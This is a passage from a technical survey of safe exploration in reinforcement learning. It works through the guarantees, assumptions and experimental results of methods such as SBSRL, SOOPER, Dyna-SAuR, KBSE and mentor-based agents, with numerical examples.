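This is the formula behind the last column of the table, except that q is now a lower limit on the chance that a single sample is close to the truth. Here n is the number of state variables, B limits how far the true dynamics are from the designer's starting model, and φ grows as ζ shrinks. If B = 1, φ = 2 and δ = 0.05, then with two state variables q is 0.67 per cent and the agent needs 444 samples. With four it needs about 66,000, and with Walker's 17 about 9 × 10¹⁸. Sampling removes the grid from the computation, but the number of samples needed for the guarantee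 still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

Even these numbers are optimistic, because φ = 2 is far too low for a realistic ζ. The budget has to shrink by

ζ × √n × T² × (highest cost per step) / (noise level),

where T is the length of a run, and this reduction must be smaller than the margin by which the starting policy is safe. For runs of 100 steps, a highest cost of 1, a noise level of 0.01, two state variables and a margin of 10, ζ has to be below 0.000007.

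After each episode, SBSRL clips the sampled functions to the current confidence intervals. As the intervals narrow, the samples become more alike, dangers that existed only in some of them disappear, and more policies pass the safety check. Among the passing policies whose total uncertainty along the simulated route reaches a threshold, the agent runs the one with the highest predicted reward. If no safe policy reaches the threshold, the agent has little left to learn from safe exploration, and exploration stops.

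Vignola and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every episode stays within budget, exploration ends after finitely many episodes, and the final policy is nearly optimal among policies connected to the starting policies by a continuous path of safe policies. They assume Gaussian noise, a correct B, and a starting policy that is safe with a margin under every dynamics function the starting model allows. They note that the budget applies to the expected cost, so a single run may exceed it.

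### Thirty samples and five networks

The programs that Vignola and colleagues tested use much less computation than the theorem requires. With Gaussian processes they used 30 samples, which in the two-variable example above would have only an 18 per cent chance of including a close one. They enforced the budget with a fixed penalty, so the planner could in principle exceed the budget. In the main experiments they also drew fresh randomness at every simulated step, so a sample was no longer one consistent function and the theorem does not apply.

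Still, the program stayed within budget in every episode on the pendulum and the cart with a pole, over five training runs each. A version that checked only the average dynamics went over budget on both. In a separate test, three ways of drawing samples led to similar final returns, between −185 and −196 on the pendulum and about −275 on the cart. The only violations in this test came on the cart when the program drew new functions after every episode, and they averaged at most 0.03 against a budget of 1.5.

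Thirty samples can be enough partly because the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. A policy is within budget if any sampled model predicts a cost at least as high as the true cost, even if that model is otherwise far from the truth. Pendulums and carts may also tolerate errors well. The experiments contained no rare dangers, so they cannot show how often 30 samples would miss one.

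For larger systems, five neural networks trained on the same data replace the samples. Vignola and colleagues call this version a heuristic that the theorems do not cover. None of the five networks is guaranteed to be close to the truth, and networks trained on the same data can all be wrong in the same way. On five simulated tasks, including one with a humanoid, this version stayed within budget throughout online learning in all 25 runs of each task. On the cart, using more networks left more of the budget unused and earned slightly less reward.

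They also tested it on a remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands a second and had to drive around tyres to reach a goal. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, with a budget of 15, so light contact with the tyres was allowed. The car started with 25,000 recorded transitions, about seven minutes of driving, from a safe but slow policy. Over 75 episodes and three training runs, it improved on that policy and stayed within budget. A version that used the average of the five networks' cost estimates had higher costs from the same starting data, so the difference comes from checking each network's estimate.

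### Handing over to a cautious policy

SBSRL approves a policy before a run and then lets the run finish. SOOPER, the method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), instead checks every action during the run. It starts with a prior policy that is safe but earns little reward, trained in a simulator or on recorded data. Before each action, the agent adds the cost of the run so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the prior policy to the end. If the total is below the budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the prior policy chooses the action.

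Suppose the cost budget is 15 and there is no discounting. The run has accumulated a cost of 4 so far. The model predicts that the proposed action, followed by the prior policy, will add 6, and the agent adds 3 for the model's uncertainty. The total of 13 is within the budget, so the agent takes the action. In a less familiar state, the allowance for uncertainty might be 7. The total would then be 17, which exceeds the budget, so the agent would hand over to the prior policy.

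The allowance replaces the search for the worst dynamics. Wendl and colleagues prove that if the allowance is large enough, the estimate is never below the true worst case. Because the check always accounts for how the agent would get out, the agent can enter states that the prior policy would have avoided. As data accumulate, the allowance shrinks and the handover comes later or not at all.

The theorem states that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within budget in every episode. Its assumptions include Gaussian noise, known Lipschitz constants, a known bound on the norm of the dynamics, and intervals that contain the true dynamics. A more demanding assumption is that, in every state, the prior policy's expected future cost is no higher than that of the best allowed policy. A designer can hardly check this in states the prior policy has never visited.

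### Ending simulated runs at the handover

SOOPER trains its main policy in the learned model, where a simulated run ends as soon as the agent would have to hand control to the prior policy. The agent then receives one final reward, a pessimistic estimate of the total reward the prior policy would collect from that state.

Suppose the race car has three routes. The prior policy's cautious route earns 6. A narrow gap between the tyres earns 2 before the handover, and the prior policy would earn at least 5 from there, so the simulated run is worth 7. A wider curve never triggers the handover and earns 10. An ordinary learning algorithm needs no rule against handovers, or penalty for them, to find that the curve is best, because the prior policy earns little after it takes over.

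If the final reward were zero, the estimated value of the gap would be 2. In a world without the curve, the car would then settle for the cautious route, worth 6, although the gap is worth 7. If the final reward were too high, the car would learn to seek the handover. SAILR, an earlier method that also ends runs when a backup policy takes over, requires the designer to choose this reward, which brings back the problem of setting a penalty. SOOPER computes it from the model. When new data show that the car can get through the gap without a handover, the simulated run no longer ends there, and the estimated value of the gap rises.

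The agent also receives a bonus for visiting uncertain states, so it does not need ActSafe's separate exploration stage. Wendl and colleagues can therefore bound the regret over all episodes, whereas ActSafe's theorem covers only the final policy. The bound grows with the square root of the number of episodes, multiplied by a term for how much there is to learn about the dynamics. If that term stayed constant, four times as many episodes would double the bound on total regret and halve the bound on average regret per episode.

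The tested version of SOOPER uses a set of neural networks, estimates uncertainty from their disagreement, and also learns the reward and cost functions. The proof requires intervals that contain the true dynamics, which disagreement between networks does not guarantee. The experiments compared SOOPER with SAILR and two standard algorithms for constrained problems, CRPO and a primal-dual method, on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those the prior policy was trained on. SOOPER was the only method that stayed within budget on all five tasks, and its reward on each was at least as high as that of any other method that stayed within budget. All the methods started from the same prior policy, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but CRPO and the primal-dual method were not designed to be safe during learning.

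SOOPER also stayed within budget when it controlled the cart from 64 by 64 pixel images, and when its prior policy came from two million recorded transitions. On a real race car with three tyres as obstacles, SOOPER started from a policy trained in a simulator. Over five training runs, it ended with about twice the prior policy's reward and satisfied the constraint throughout.

Vignola and colleagues later compared SBSRL with SOOPER on their five simulated tasks. The comparison was like for like, because they built SOOPER's prior policy from the same offline training that they used to start SBSRL. SBSRL stayed within budget and earned higher rewards than the safe baselines. The two methods' race car results are not directly comparable, because SOOPER's car started from a simulator and SBSRL's from recordings of the real car.

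### A filter that avoids what the model does not know

Dyna-SAuR, a method by Eisele and colleagues, does not need the safe backup policy that SOOPER requires. It starts with a definition of failure and some recorded data, and learns a safety filter along with the task policy. It also returns to forbidding failure outright.

A set of neural networks learns the dynamics, and the program treats a state-action pair as certain if the networks' predictions of the next state nearly agree. The filter trains entirely in simulated runs. It receives a reward of 1 for each step on which the pair is certain and the state has not failed. Otherwise, the run ends with a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99. Because uncertainty is penalized in the same way as failure, the filter learns to turn back while it can still avoid both. In effect, it approximates a viability kernel that counts uncertain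 pairs as failures.

In each state, the filter divides the space of actions with a straight boundary and replaces any action on the disallowed side with the nearest allowed one. For a robot with two motors, each set between −1 and 1, the filter might require the first motor to be at 0.5 or more. It would then change a proposed action of (0.2, 0.3) to (0.5, 0.3). A straight boundary is enough when the action affects the motion linearly, but other systems may need a curved one.

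A filter could keep the robot safe by forbidding almost everything, so training also applies a small penalty to more restrictive boundaries. When Eisele and colleagues removed this penalty, the filter still worked but the robot earned less reward. When they made the filter learn the boundary's coefficients directly, as the earlier method DH-RL does, it never became reliable. Their own encoding represents only boundaries that cross the permitted range of actions, so the filter has far fewer useless options to search.

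The region grows because the filtered policy collects real data near the edge of where the networks agree. The networks then agree on more pairs, so the next filter forbids fewer pairs. Eisele and colleagues prove that their coding of the boundaries is complete and free of duplicates, and they derive a lower bound on the expected time to failure from exact values of the filter's reward. They do not prove that the real robot is safe, because safety in the model carries over to the robot only where the model is accurate, and agreement between networks suggests that it is accurate but does not prove it.

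Dyna-SAuR was tested on Walker and on a cart-pole task whose goal lay at the edge of the cart's permitted range, with ten training runs each. It failed at least 100 times less often than every baseline, and at most once per run on the cart-pole task. Among the methods with a safety mechanism, it earned the most reward on the cart-pole task and about as much as the best on Walker.

The comparisons with DH-RL and PPO-Lagrangian, a standard method with an adjustable penalty, are on only roughly equal terms. Neither can learn directly from recorded data, so Eisele and colleagues let both practise in the environment for as many steps as Dyna-SAuR had in its recordings, and counted failures only afterwards. This gave them the same amount of early experience, but with different content. The third baseline, Infoprop-Dyna, had the same recordings as Dyna-SAuR and a similar model, but no filter. It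 earned more reward than all the safe methods on both tasks and failed far more often, which is the best evidence that the filter prevented the failures.

The region where the model was certain spread from the recordings to the distant goal on the cart, but it grew less on Walker, and the rewards there levelled off. In 17 dimensions the model can be uncertain in many directions, and a policy that avoids uncertainty collects little data about most of them.

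### Barrier functions for random dynamics

Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set a limit on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. Their method, KBSE, has no starting policy and no recorded data. It learns a barrier function B, a different object from the barrier of Castellano and colleagues. This one is never negative, is at most η in the starting state and at least ν in every unsafe state, and rises by at most c per step on average. A theorem that Harold Kushner published in 1967 then gives

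probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps ≤ (η + cT)/ν.

If B starts at 0.05, is at least 1 in unsafe states and rises by at most c = 0.001 per step, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 100 steps is at most 0.15. Over 1,000 steps the bound is 1.05, which is useless, so long tasks need a very small c.

KBSE estimates the average rise without knowing the dynamics by taking a weighted average of B over the recorded next states, with more weight on transitions that began from similar states and actions. It then adds a margin for error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. With 10,000 samples and 95 per cent confidence, the paper's formula gives an error radius of at least 0.034. Even if the estimated rise were zero everywhere, the margin would add at least 0.034ν to c, and the bound would reach 6.9 over the 200 steps of a pendulum run. Reducing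 the margin's contribution to the bound to 0.05 would take about 190 million samples.

The paper's printed formula for c also does not match the theorem. The theorem requires a c that holds in every state for some action, so c should be computed from the best action in the worst state, but the formula uses the worst action in the best state. If the program follows the formula, c may be too small and the stated safety probabilities too high.

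When the barrier signals a violation, KBSE fits a linear model to the most recent transitions and uses it to find the closest action that keeps B at or below ν in the next state. The theorem does not cover this correction because the linear model has its own error.

| Task | Violations in training | Share of training by which 90% had occurred | Stated safety probability | Test reward | Best baseline's test reward |
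|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 4,211 | 82% | 0.643 | −165 | −120 |
| Mountain car | 342 | 82% | 0.572 | 93 | 94 |
| Inverted pendulum | 24 | 7% | 0.972 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hopper | 5,250 | 69% | 0.958 | 3,204 | 2,992 |
| Walker | 7,289 | 27% | 0.915 | 3,820 | 2,042 |
| Ant | 105,113 | 53% | 0.729 | 5,820 | 1,404 |
| Humanoid | 923 | 21% | 0.872 | 5,483 | 5,470 |

The policies trained with KBSE did well on the larger robots. They had no violations in testing on the last five tasks, while every baseline had some on Walker and Ant. But on the pendulum, KBSE earned less reward than all four baselines, which used adjustable penalties, and on the mountain car it had the most violations of any method.

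The evidence about safety during learning is much weaker. We cannot tell whether KBSE prevented any violations, because Majumdar and colleagues do not report how many the baselines had in training. They omit these counts on the grounds that the baselines do not work with a permitted probability of violation, but violations can be counted for any agent. They write that violations fell significantly in the later stages of training, but the fall was slight on the pendulum and the mountain car, since even evenly spread violations would put 90 per cent of the total in the first 90 per cent of training. The Walker count can't be compared with Dyna-SAuR's because the two papers define violations differently and Dyna-SAuR began with recorded data.

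### Getting a first estimate from recordings

All these methods except KBSE start from prior knowledge, and for a real machine recordings are often the easiest source. Wang and Zhang's method, MoViL, could use them to make a first estimate of the viability kernel. On the simple car, it learned from 200,000 recorded transitions, and its estimate reached 99.3 per cent overlap with the kernel computed on the grid. Training took 46 seconds, compared with about 50 minutes for a method that knew the dynamics and was about as accurate.

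For a first estimate, the kind of error matters more than the overlap. MoViL wrongly labelled 0.42 per cent of the unviable states as viable. FISOR, an earlier method that learned from the same recordings, made no such errors but rejected 5.5 per cent of the viable states, compared with 0.62 per cent for MoViL. An agent that will keep exploring might do better with FISOR's errors, because it can correct the label of a wrongly rejected state later but may not survive entering an unviable state labelled viable.

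The theorem behind MoViL assumes deterministic dynamics, limited network errors, and recordings in which safe continuations are common enough to learn from. The estimate may omit a viable state if the recorded driver always crashed from it. Wang and Zhang also tested the method on 17 larger robot and driving tasks, and it met the average cost limit on all of them. In all of these tests the estimate stayed fixed after training, so it is unknown how well it would work for an agent that keeps exploring.

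## What can be guaranteed during learning, and what cannot

The strongest safety guarantee in this field is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never violates the constraint, however long it runs. CoLSafe-MDP has a theorem of this kind.

Castellano and colleagues guarantee that the expected number of unsafe actions stays below a fixed limit, though their agent will almost certainly do some harm early on.

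Other theorems guarantee only that the total violation grows more slowly than time, so the average violation per step shrinks towards zero. Heim and colleagues offer only an even weaker guarantee of safety after convergence, which does not limit the number of failures before then.

A shrinking average still permits a great many failures. Suppose a theorem limits the number of crashes in T steps to √T.

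| Steps | Crashes allowed | Crashes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01% |

An agent that crashed at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would meet this theorem's guarantee and never stop crashing. The guarantee is reasonable for something like an energy quota, where the agent can make up for an excess later. Per-run cost budgets, like those of ActSafe and SBSRL, are even looser, because the total cost can keep growing in proportion to the number of runs.

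### The price of obeying an unknown constraint

Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, work out how much reward an agent has to give up to obey a constraint in every round while it is still learning what the constraint is. Their answer applies to problems without states, where an action in one round has no effect on the next.

1. The agent sees a context, such as the day's weather.
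2. It chooses an action.
3. It learns the loss, between 0 and 1, that each action would have brought in this round.
4. It receives a noisy reading of the safety value of its own action. The action is safe if the true value is 0 or less.

An opponent may choose the contexts and the losses. The agent knows some starting actions that are certainly safe and a class of functions that contains the true safety function. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best single action that would have been safe in every round. In the version presented at ICML in 2025, Sridharan and Yoo instead compare the agent's loss with that of the best safe policy from a known class.

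The algorithm combines two existing learning methods, called oracles. The regression oracle predicts the safety values, and its total squared error over T rounds has a known upper bound, which grows only like d log T for a linear function of d variables. The learning oracle is given a list of permitted actions in each round and chooses among them with low regret, without any further safety check.

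After each round, the agent keeps only the safety functions that fit the regression oracle's predictions well enough. An action belongs to the pessimistic set if it is safe under all the remaining functions, and to the optimistic set if it is safe under at least one. The learning oracle picks an action from the optimistic set. Because this set contains every safe action, playing the oracle's picks would keep the loss low, but they may be unsafe. The agent therefore converts each pick into an action from the pessimistic set and plays that instead.

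### How often the agent can be surprised

The regret depends partly on the eluder dimension, which measures how quickly observing some actions reveals whether others are safe. An action is ε-independent of earlier actions if two functions in the class can nearly agree on all the earlier ones (the square root of their summed squared differences is at most ε) and still differ by more than ε on the new one. The eluder dimension at ε is the length of the longest sequence in which every action is ε′-independent of those before it, for the same ε′ ≥ ε throughout.

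For straight lines through the origin, one accurate reading at any point other than the origin determines the whole line. For linear functions of d variables, the dimension is of order d log(1/ε). At the other extreme, suppose there are N actions, exactly one of them is unsafe, and nothing else is known. A safe reading at one action then doesn't show which of the others is unsafe, and the dimension is N − 1.

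A small eluder dimension is not enough, because the agent can take readings only from actions it has already certified. Sridharan and Yoo therefore define a measure of how hard safe learning is:

V = (loss of the action played − loss of the recommended action) − κ × (width at the action played).

The width is the largest disagreement among the remaining safety functions about that action, so it measures how much the agent can learn by playing the action. The number κ is how much extra loss the agent will accept per unit of width. If the recommended action has a loss of 0.2, the action played has a loss of 0.5, and the width is 0.1, then V is 0 at κ = 3. If the width is 0 instead, V is 0.3 for every κ, because the agent takes on 0.3 of extra loss and learns nothing.

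When the losses are uncertain, V takes the worst case, and the agent chooses its safe action to make V as small as possible. With probability at least 1 − 3δ, every action is safe and the regret is at most

total V + κ × min over α of [αT + 20RE/α] + (regret of the learning oracle) + √(2T log(1/δ)),

where R is the regression oracle's error limit and E is the eluder dimension at scale α. If 20RE were fixed at 100, the bracket would be smallest at α = √(100/T), where it equals 2√(100T). For a million rounds that is 20,000, or 2 per cent of the largest possible loss, before multiplying by κ.

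### When safe learning is impossible

Sridharan and Yoo also prove a lower bound on regret. If, for some κ, the average of V stays above zero as the number of rounds grows, no algorithm that obeys the constraint in every round with high probability can make its average regret approach zero.

The agent eventually learns the safety values of its certified actions to any desired accuracy, so the width disappears from V and only the lost reward remains. The agent is then limited to a set of actions that are all worse than the best safe action by at least some amount c. Every action outside this set is unsafe under some function that fits all the data. Further play cannot enlarge the set, so the regret is at least cT.

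The proof covers only a fixed loss without contexts and assumes that every unsafe action has the same loss as the best safe one. It gives no bound on how many rounds it takes for the difficulty to appear. But it shows that a large total V is a real obstacle and not a weakness of the paper's algorithm.

An agent that may take only certified actions can fail to learn even a linear safety function, though linear functions are among the easiest to learn. Suppose an action is a vector a, its safety value is f · a with f unknown, and the only certified action is a = 0. The safety value is then 0 whatever f is, so the agent's measurements contain only noise and give it no information about f. Without that information it cannot certify any other action, so it plays 0 forever.

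The difficulty disappears if the designer cares only about total violation over time, because the agent can then play the learning oracle's recommendation directly and V drops out of the bound. The total violation is at most the bracketed term in the formula above, which is of order √T for linear constraints, up to logarithmic factors. In this total, a safe action with value −0.5 can cancel an unsafe one with value +0.5. But the bound also holds when only the violations are summed, because no recommended action can violate the constraint by more than that action's width.

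### Scaling an action down

For linear constraints, Sridharan and Yoo make a recommended action safe simply by shrinking it. Suppose a motor has settings from 0 to 5, and the strain on it is f times the setting and must not exceed 1. The true f is 0.4, so settings up to 2.5 are safe. At first the agent knows only that settings up to 1 are safe, which means f is at most 1. Suppose higher settings always bring lower losses, so the learning oracle recommends the highest setting that might be safe.

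| Range left for f | Highest setting that might be safe | Highest certified setting | Scaling factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| at most 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 5 | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 3.33 | 2 | 0.60 |
| 0.38 to 0.42 | 2.63 | 2.38 | 0.90 |

The agent scales the recommended action by the largest factor that puts it in the certified set. The scaled action is safe for every f that is still possible, and the measurement from taking it narrows those possibilities.

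This works well because the agent learns most when it has to shrink an action most. When the agent shrinks an action by a factor γ, the worst remaining f predicts a strain of exactly 1 at the shrunken setting. The recommendation might be safe at full size, so some other remaining f predicts a strain of at most 1 there, and at most γ after shrinking. The two predictions for the shrunken action therefore differ by at least 1 − γ. The loss from shrinking is at most proportional to 1 − γ, so a fixed κ is enough to keep V at or below zero in every round. In general, this κ is the steepest slope of the loss times the size of the largest action, divided by the constraint's limit b (here 1).

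With linear losses, the regret is then of order (d/b) × √T × log(T/(dδ)). An earlier method, which explored first and exploited afterwards, had regret of order T^(2/3). If we count only the powers of T, the new bound is 1,000 after a million rounds and the old one is 10,000. Hutchinson and colleagues also reached √T at about the same time.

Shrinking actions toward zero requires the zero action to be safe with a margin. This excludes problems like the spaceship, where only full thrust avoids a crash in state 3, so an agent that halved its thrust to be careful would destroy the ship. Sridharan and Yoo leave problems with states to future work. Outside special cases such as the linear one, their result shows that a good algorithm exists but does not provide a practical one.

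### Two worlds that look the same

When actions have lasting effects, no algorithm can guarantee low regret in every possible world. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example. An agent receives a reward of 1 per step as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it enters a trap, a state it can never leave, and receives 0 from then on. In a second world, a and b are swapped. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart before its first step, so either first action traps it in one of them. Choosing by coin toss gives an expected regret of about half the number of steps in both worlds.

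Even with a familiar safe action available, no rule can be both nearly always safe in a world where an untried action is fatal and nearly optimal in a world where that action is rewarding. Suppose the familiar action earns 0, and the untried action is fatal in one world but earns 1 per step in the other. Until the agent tries it, both worlds produce identical experience, so any rule tries it with the same probability in both. If that probability is at most 5 per cent, the agent never collects the reward in at least 95 per cent of runs in the good world.

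The continuity assumptions of earlier sections help only because they rule out one of the two worlds in advance. Another option is to assume that the agent can recover from any mistake. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) uses a similar example, with one initial state and two that the agent can never leave, to show why learning can fail. It then shows that learning is possible in weakly communicating environments, where, roughly, the agent can get from any state that matters in the long run to any other. That assumption excludes the traps considered here.

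### Putting a probability on disaster

A designer can also give the agent a probability for each world. Suppose the untried action has a 1 per cent chance of causing a loss of 10,000, and otherwise gains 1 on every step. Over n steps its expected value is

0.99 × n − 0.01 × 10,000 = 0.99n − 100,

which is positive only if n is above about 101. An agent with 50 steps left should leave the action alone, and one with 1,000 steps left should try it. Discounting matters too. At γ = 0.99, the gains add up to 100, so trying is worth 99 − 100 = −1, however long the agent runs.

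This settles what the agent should do but does not make it safe. An agent with 1,000 steps left is right to try the action, but it still suffers the disaster in 1 per cent of cases. If it meets 100 independent actions of this kind and tries them all, its chance of avoiding every disaster is 0.99^100, or 37 per cent. The break-even point also depends heavily on the assumed 1 per cent risk. It is about 204 steps at 2 per cent and about 10 at 0.1 per cent. The agent can't measure this risk before it tries the action, so the estimate has to come from the designer or from related experience.

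### Exploring only where the agent can return

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) builds on such probabilities. The agent has a belief over possible dynamics and may use only δ-safe policies. A policy is δ-safe if, when the designer recalls the agent at a random time, a return policy gets it back to its home state with probability at least δ. The safety level δ should be close to 1.

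The agent has to choose its return policy without knowing which dynamics are true. Suppose the way back leads up in one possible world and left in the other, each with probability one half. A way back exists in both worlds, but the agent does not know which it is, so Moldovan and Abbeel count the trip as unsafe. They also show that planning with the average of the possible dynamics can make an unsafe policy look safe.

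They argue that safety is a property of whole policies, not of states or state-action pairs. If taking an action in a given state breaks the robot 1 per cent of the time, a policy that takes it ten times is 90 per cent safe, and one that takes it 100 times is 37 per cent safe. So if the required safety level is 80 per cent, the state-action pair can't be classed as safe or unsafe on its own. This argument is compatible with using the viable set, which assumes that the designer tolerates no risk.

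Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that can be checked efficiently. They plan with the average dynamics but subtract a correction for uncertainty at every step. Suppose a step leads either home or into a pit, and the probability of reaching home is equally likely to be 0.9 or 1.0. The true chance of getting home is 0.95, but the correction subtracts 0.025 for each of the two destinations, leaving 0.90. Every policy that passes the stricter test is δ-safe, but the agent may reject good policies.

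The guarantee is only as reliable as the belief, and it covers one plan at a time. The algorithm as printed replans after every step and treats the agent's current state as the new home, so small risks from successive plans can add up.

### What curiosity leads to

An agent required to eventually find the best policy has a worse problem than slow exploration. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) considers agents that must cope with any world a computer could simulate, including worlds whose rules change over time. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such world, the gap between its expected future reward and the best achievable from its current position shrinks to zero.

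Because this standard is applied from the agent's current position, it is easy to meet in a trap. Every action there is equally bad, so any action counts as optimal, and the standard does not penalize the agent for having entered the trap.

They prove that, with probability 1, every event either happens to such an agent or becomes inaccessible to it. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is either eventually destroyed or permanently loses any recognisable chance of destroying itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world could lose the ability to destroy itself only by losing much of its power to act.

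The agent can never rule out that something it has tried many times will turn out better next time, so it has to keep trying everything. If a recurring opportunity has a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying the agent on each try, the agent has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 tries and a 0.0045 per cent chance of surviving 10,000.

The theorem assumes that the true world offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring. It also applies only to agents that exclude no computable world in advance. It doesn't apply to SafeMDP, because SafeMDP assumes smoothness, which excludes most computable worlds, and aims only at what it can certify as safe from its starting region. The theorem rules out guaranteeing that an agent that excludes no computable world will eventually act optimally in a world with real dangers, but it is no argument against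 cautious exploration.

### Letting someone else take the first step

Cohen and colleagues respond with an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more about its world by doing so. As it learns, it has less left to find out, so the probability of handing over goes to zero. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor. In a simple simulated world with traps and a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents.

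A Bayesian agent can be even more cautious and judge each action by the worst world it considers plausible. In the two-world example, it would never try the new action on its own, so it too needs a mentor to make progress. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) belongs to this line of work, which combines Bayesian inference with asking for help. But a guarantee about behavior in the limit doesn't cover what happens before then. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, point out that the reward guarantees in both of these papers measure the agent's performance from whatever state its earlier errors have left it in.

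The guarantee for Kosoy's agent includes those errors. The agent may delegate any step to an advisor. In every state, the advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and must take a long-term optimal action with probability greater than some ε. The advisor can therefore be mediocre, and if no action is dangerous, it can even choose at random.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the dynamics and the advisor's behaviour. It regularly picks one at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers plausible. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor never enters a trap. If not, the agent delegates to the advisor. In the example with actions a and b, a single delegation shows which action is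 safe.

For a discount factor γ, the planning horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps. Kosoy proves that total regret grows like the horizon to the power 3/4, and the number of delegations like the horizon to the power 1/4. For a horizon of a million steps, these powers are about 31,600 and 32. The agent can do much better than its advisor because it learns to take the good actions every time.

The factors left out of these figures are large. With ten hypotheses, three actions, ε = 0.1 and a value of 1 for the term that measures the loss from non-fatal errors, the regret bound drops below the worst possible regret only when the horizon exceeds about 60 million steps, even if the theorem's unspecified constant is 1. The theorem also requires finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, and one of the hypotheses must be true.

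### Small risks that add up

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do not use a list of hypotheses. In their model, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent's overall chance of survival is the product of these probabilities. An average risk that goes to zero is not enough, because the total risk can still grow, as it did with √T crashes. They therefore require that the agent's total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, goes to zero as the planned number of steps grows.

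They first show that a mentor and smoothness together are not enough. Imagine inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and divide this range into 10,000 sections. In each section one of two actions is perfectly safe, and the other has a risk that rises from 0 at the edges to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. Nothing learned in one section helps in the next. Suppose the agent has a million steps and asks for help 1,000 times, so that it knows the right action in at most a tenth of the sections. It guesses in the rest and is wrong about half the time. The average risk of a wrong action is 1 in 40,000, so the expected number of catastrophes, if the agent could go on after each one, is

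1,000,000 × 0.9 × 0.5 / 40,000 = 11.25.

The chance of avoiding them all is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000, even though no single mistake was very dangerous and the mentor would have been perfectly safe. In general, if the share of steps on which an agent asks for help goes to zero, its worst-case chance of catastrophe goes to 1.

The solution is to assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn. The 2025 paper gives a more general version of the algorithm.

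1. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action.
2. If the mentor has recommended that same action in some earlier state within distance ε of the present one, the agent takes it.
3. Otherwise the agent asks the mentor and copies the answer.
4. The agent also asks at random times, to train the learning algorithm.

The learning algorithm limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance test limits how dangerous each one is. When the agent makes a mistake, it takes an action the mentor chose in a state at most ε away. The paper assumes that copying the mentor's action from a similar state adds at most L times the distance between the two states to the risk, so each mistake adds at most Lε.

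Suppose there are two actions, states lie on a line, L = 1, and a learner told the right answer every time would make at most three mistakes. Over a million steps, the agent uses ε = 0.001 and asks the mentor at random on about 3.2 per cent of steps. It is told the right answer about 32 times less often than that learner, so it makes up to 95 mistakes. If the mentor is perfectly safe, the total risk is at most 95 × 0.001, or 9.5 per cent. Over a trillion steps, the agent uses ε = 0.000001 and makes up to 3,000 mistakes, but the total risk falls to at most 0.3 per cent.

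The 2025 paper extends this to agents whose actions change the state, with no resets and no assumption that mistakes are reversible. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues prove that the agent's regret is at most the bound on extra risk multiplied by one more than the number of steps. In the example, this regret bound is 9.5 per cent of the largest possible reward over a million steps. Regret compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and chooses their own actions from there, so an agent that falls into a trap the mentor would have avoided adds to its regret on every later step.

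### How often the agent needs help

The share of steps on which this agent asks for help falls as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is the number of state variables. The table leaves out constant factors.

| Variables | Share of a million steps | Share of a billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 10% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |
| 17, as in Walker | 68% | 56% |

After a billion steps, a walking robot would still rely on its mentor for most decisions. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest starting it with recorded data, since it currently learns only by asking questions. The agent must also measure exactly how far the present state is from earlier ones, which amounts to detecting unfamiliar situations perfectly.

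The agent doesn't need to know L, but this is less of an advantage over CoLSafe-MDP than it seems, because the bound on risk is still proportional to L. If L were 1,000 in the example instead of 1, the bound for a million steps would be 95, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1, and the agent couldn't learn this from its experience.

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, the agent can decline to act instead of asking a mentor. If inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, its expected regret grows more slowly than time. However, declining has to be harmless. This is often the case for a program that recommends treatments to a doctor, but never for a ship in the air.

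### Does a mentor only move the problem?

One objection is that a safe mentor is itself a form of prior knowledge, because the mentor has to know which actions are fatal, and somebody must have learned that before the agent started. The objection is logically correct. The two-world argument shows that the missing information has to come from outside the agent's own safe experience, and Kosoy agrees that nobody can solve the problem without prior knowledge.

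Kosoy replies that for any task a person can do, the knowledge already exists, and the hard part is getting it into the machine. Much of what people know is intuitive and difficult to write down. A driver may know when to slow down on an icy road without being able to give a Lipschitz constant for it. A mentor also has to judge only the situations that come up, whereas the designer of a safety constraint has to cover every situation in advance.

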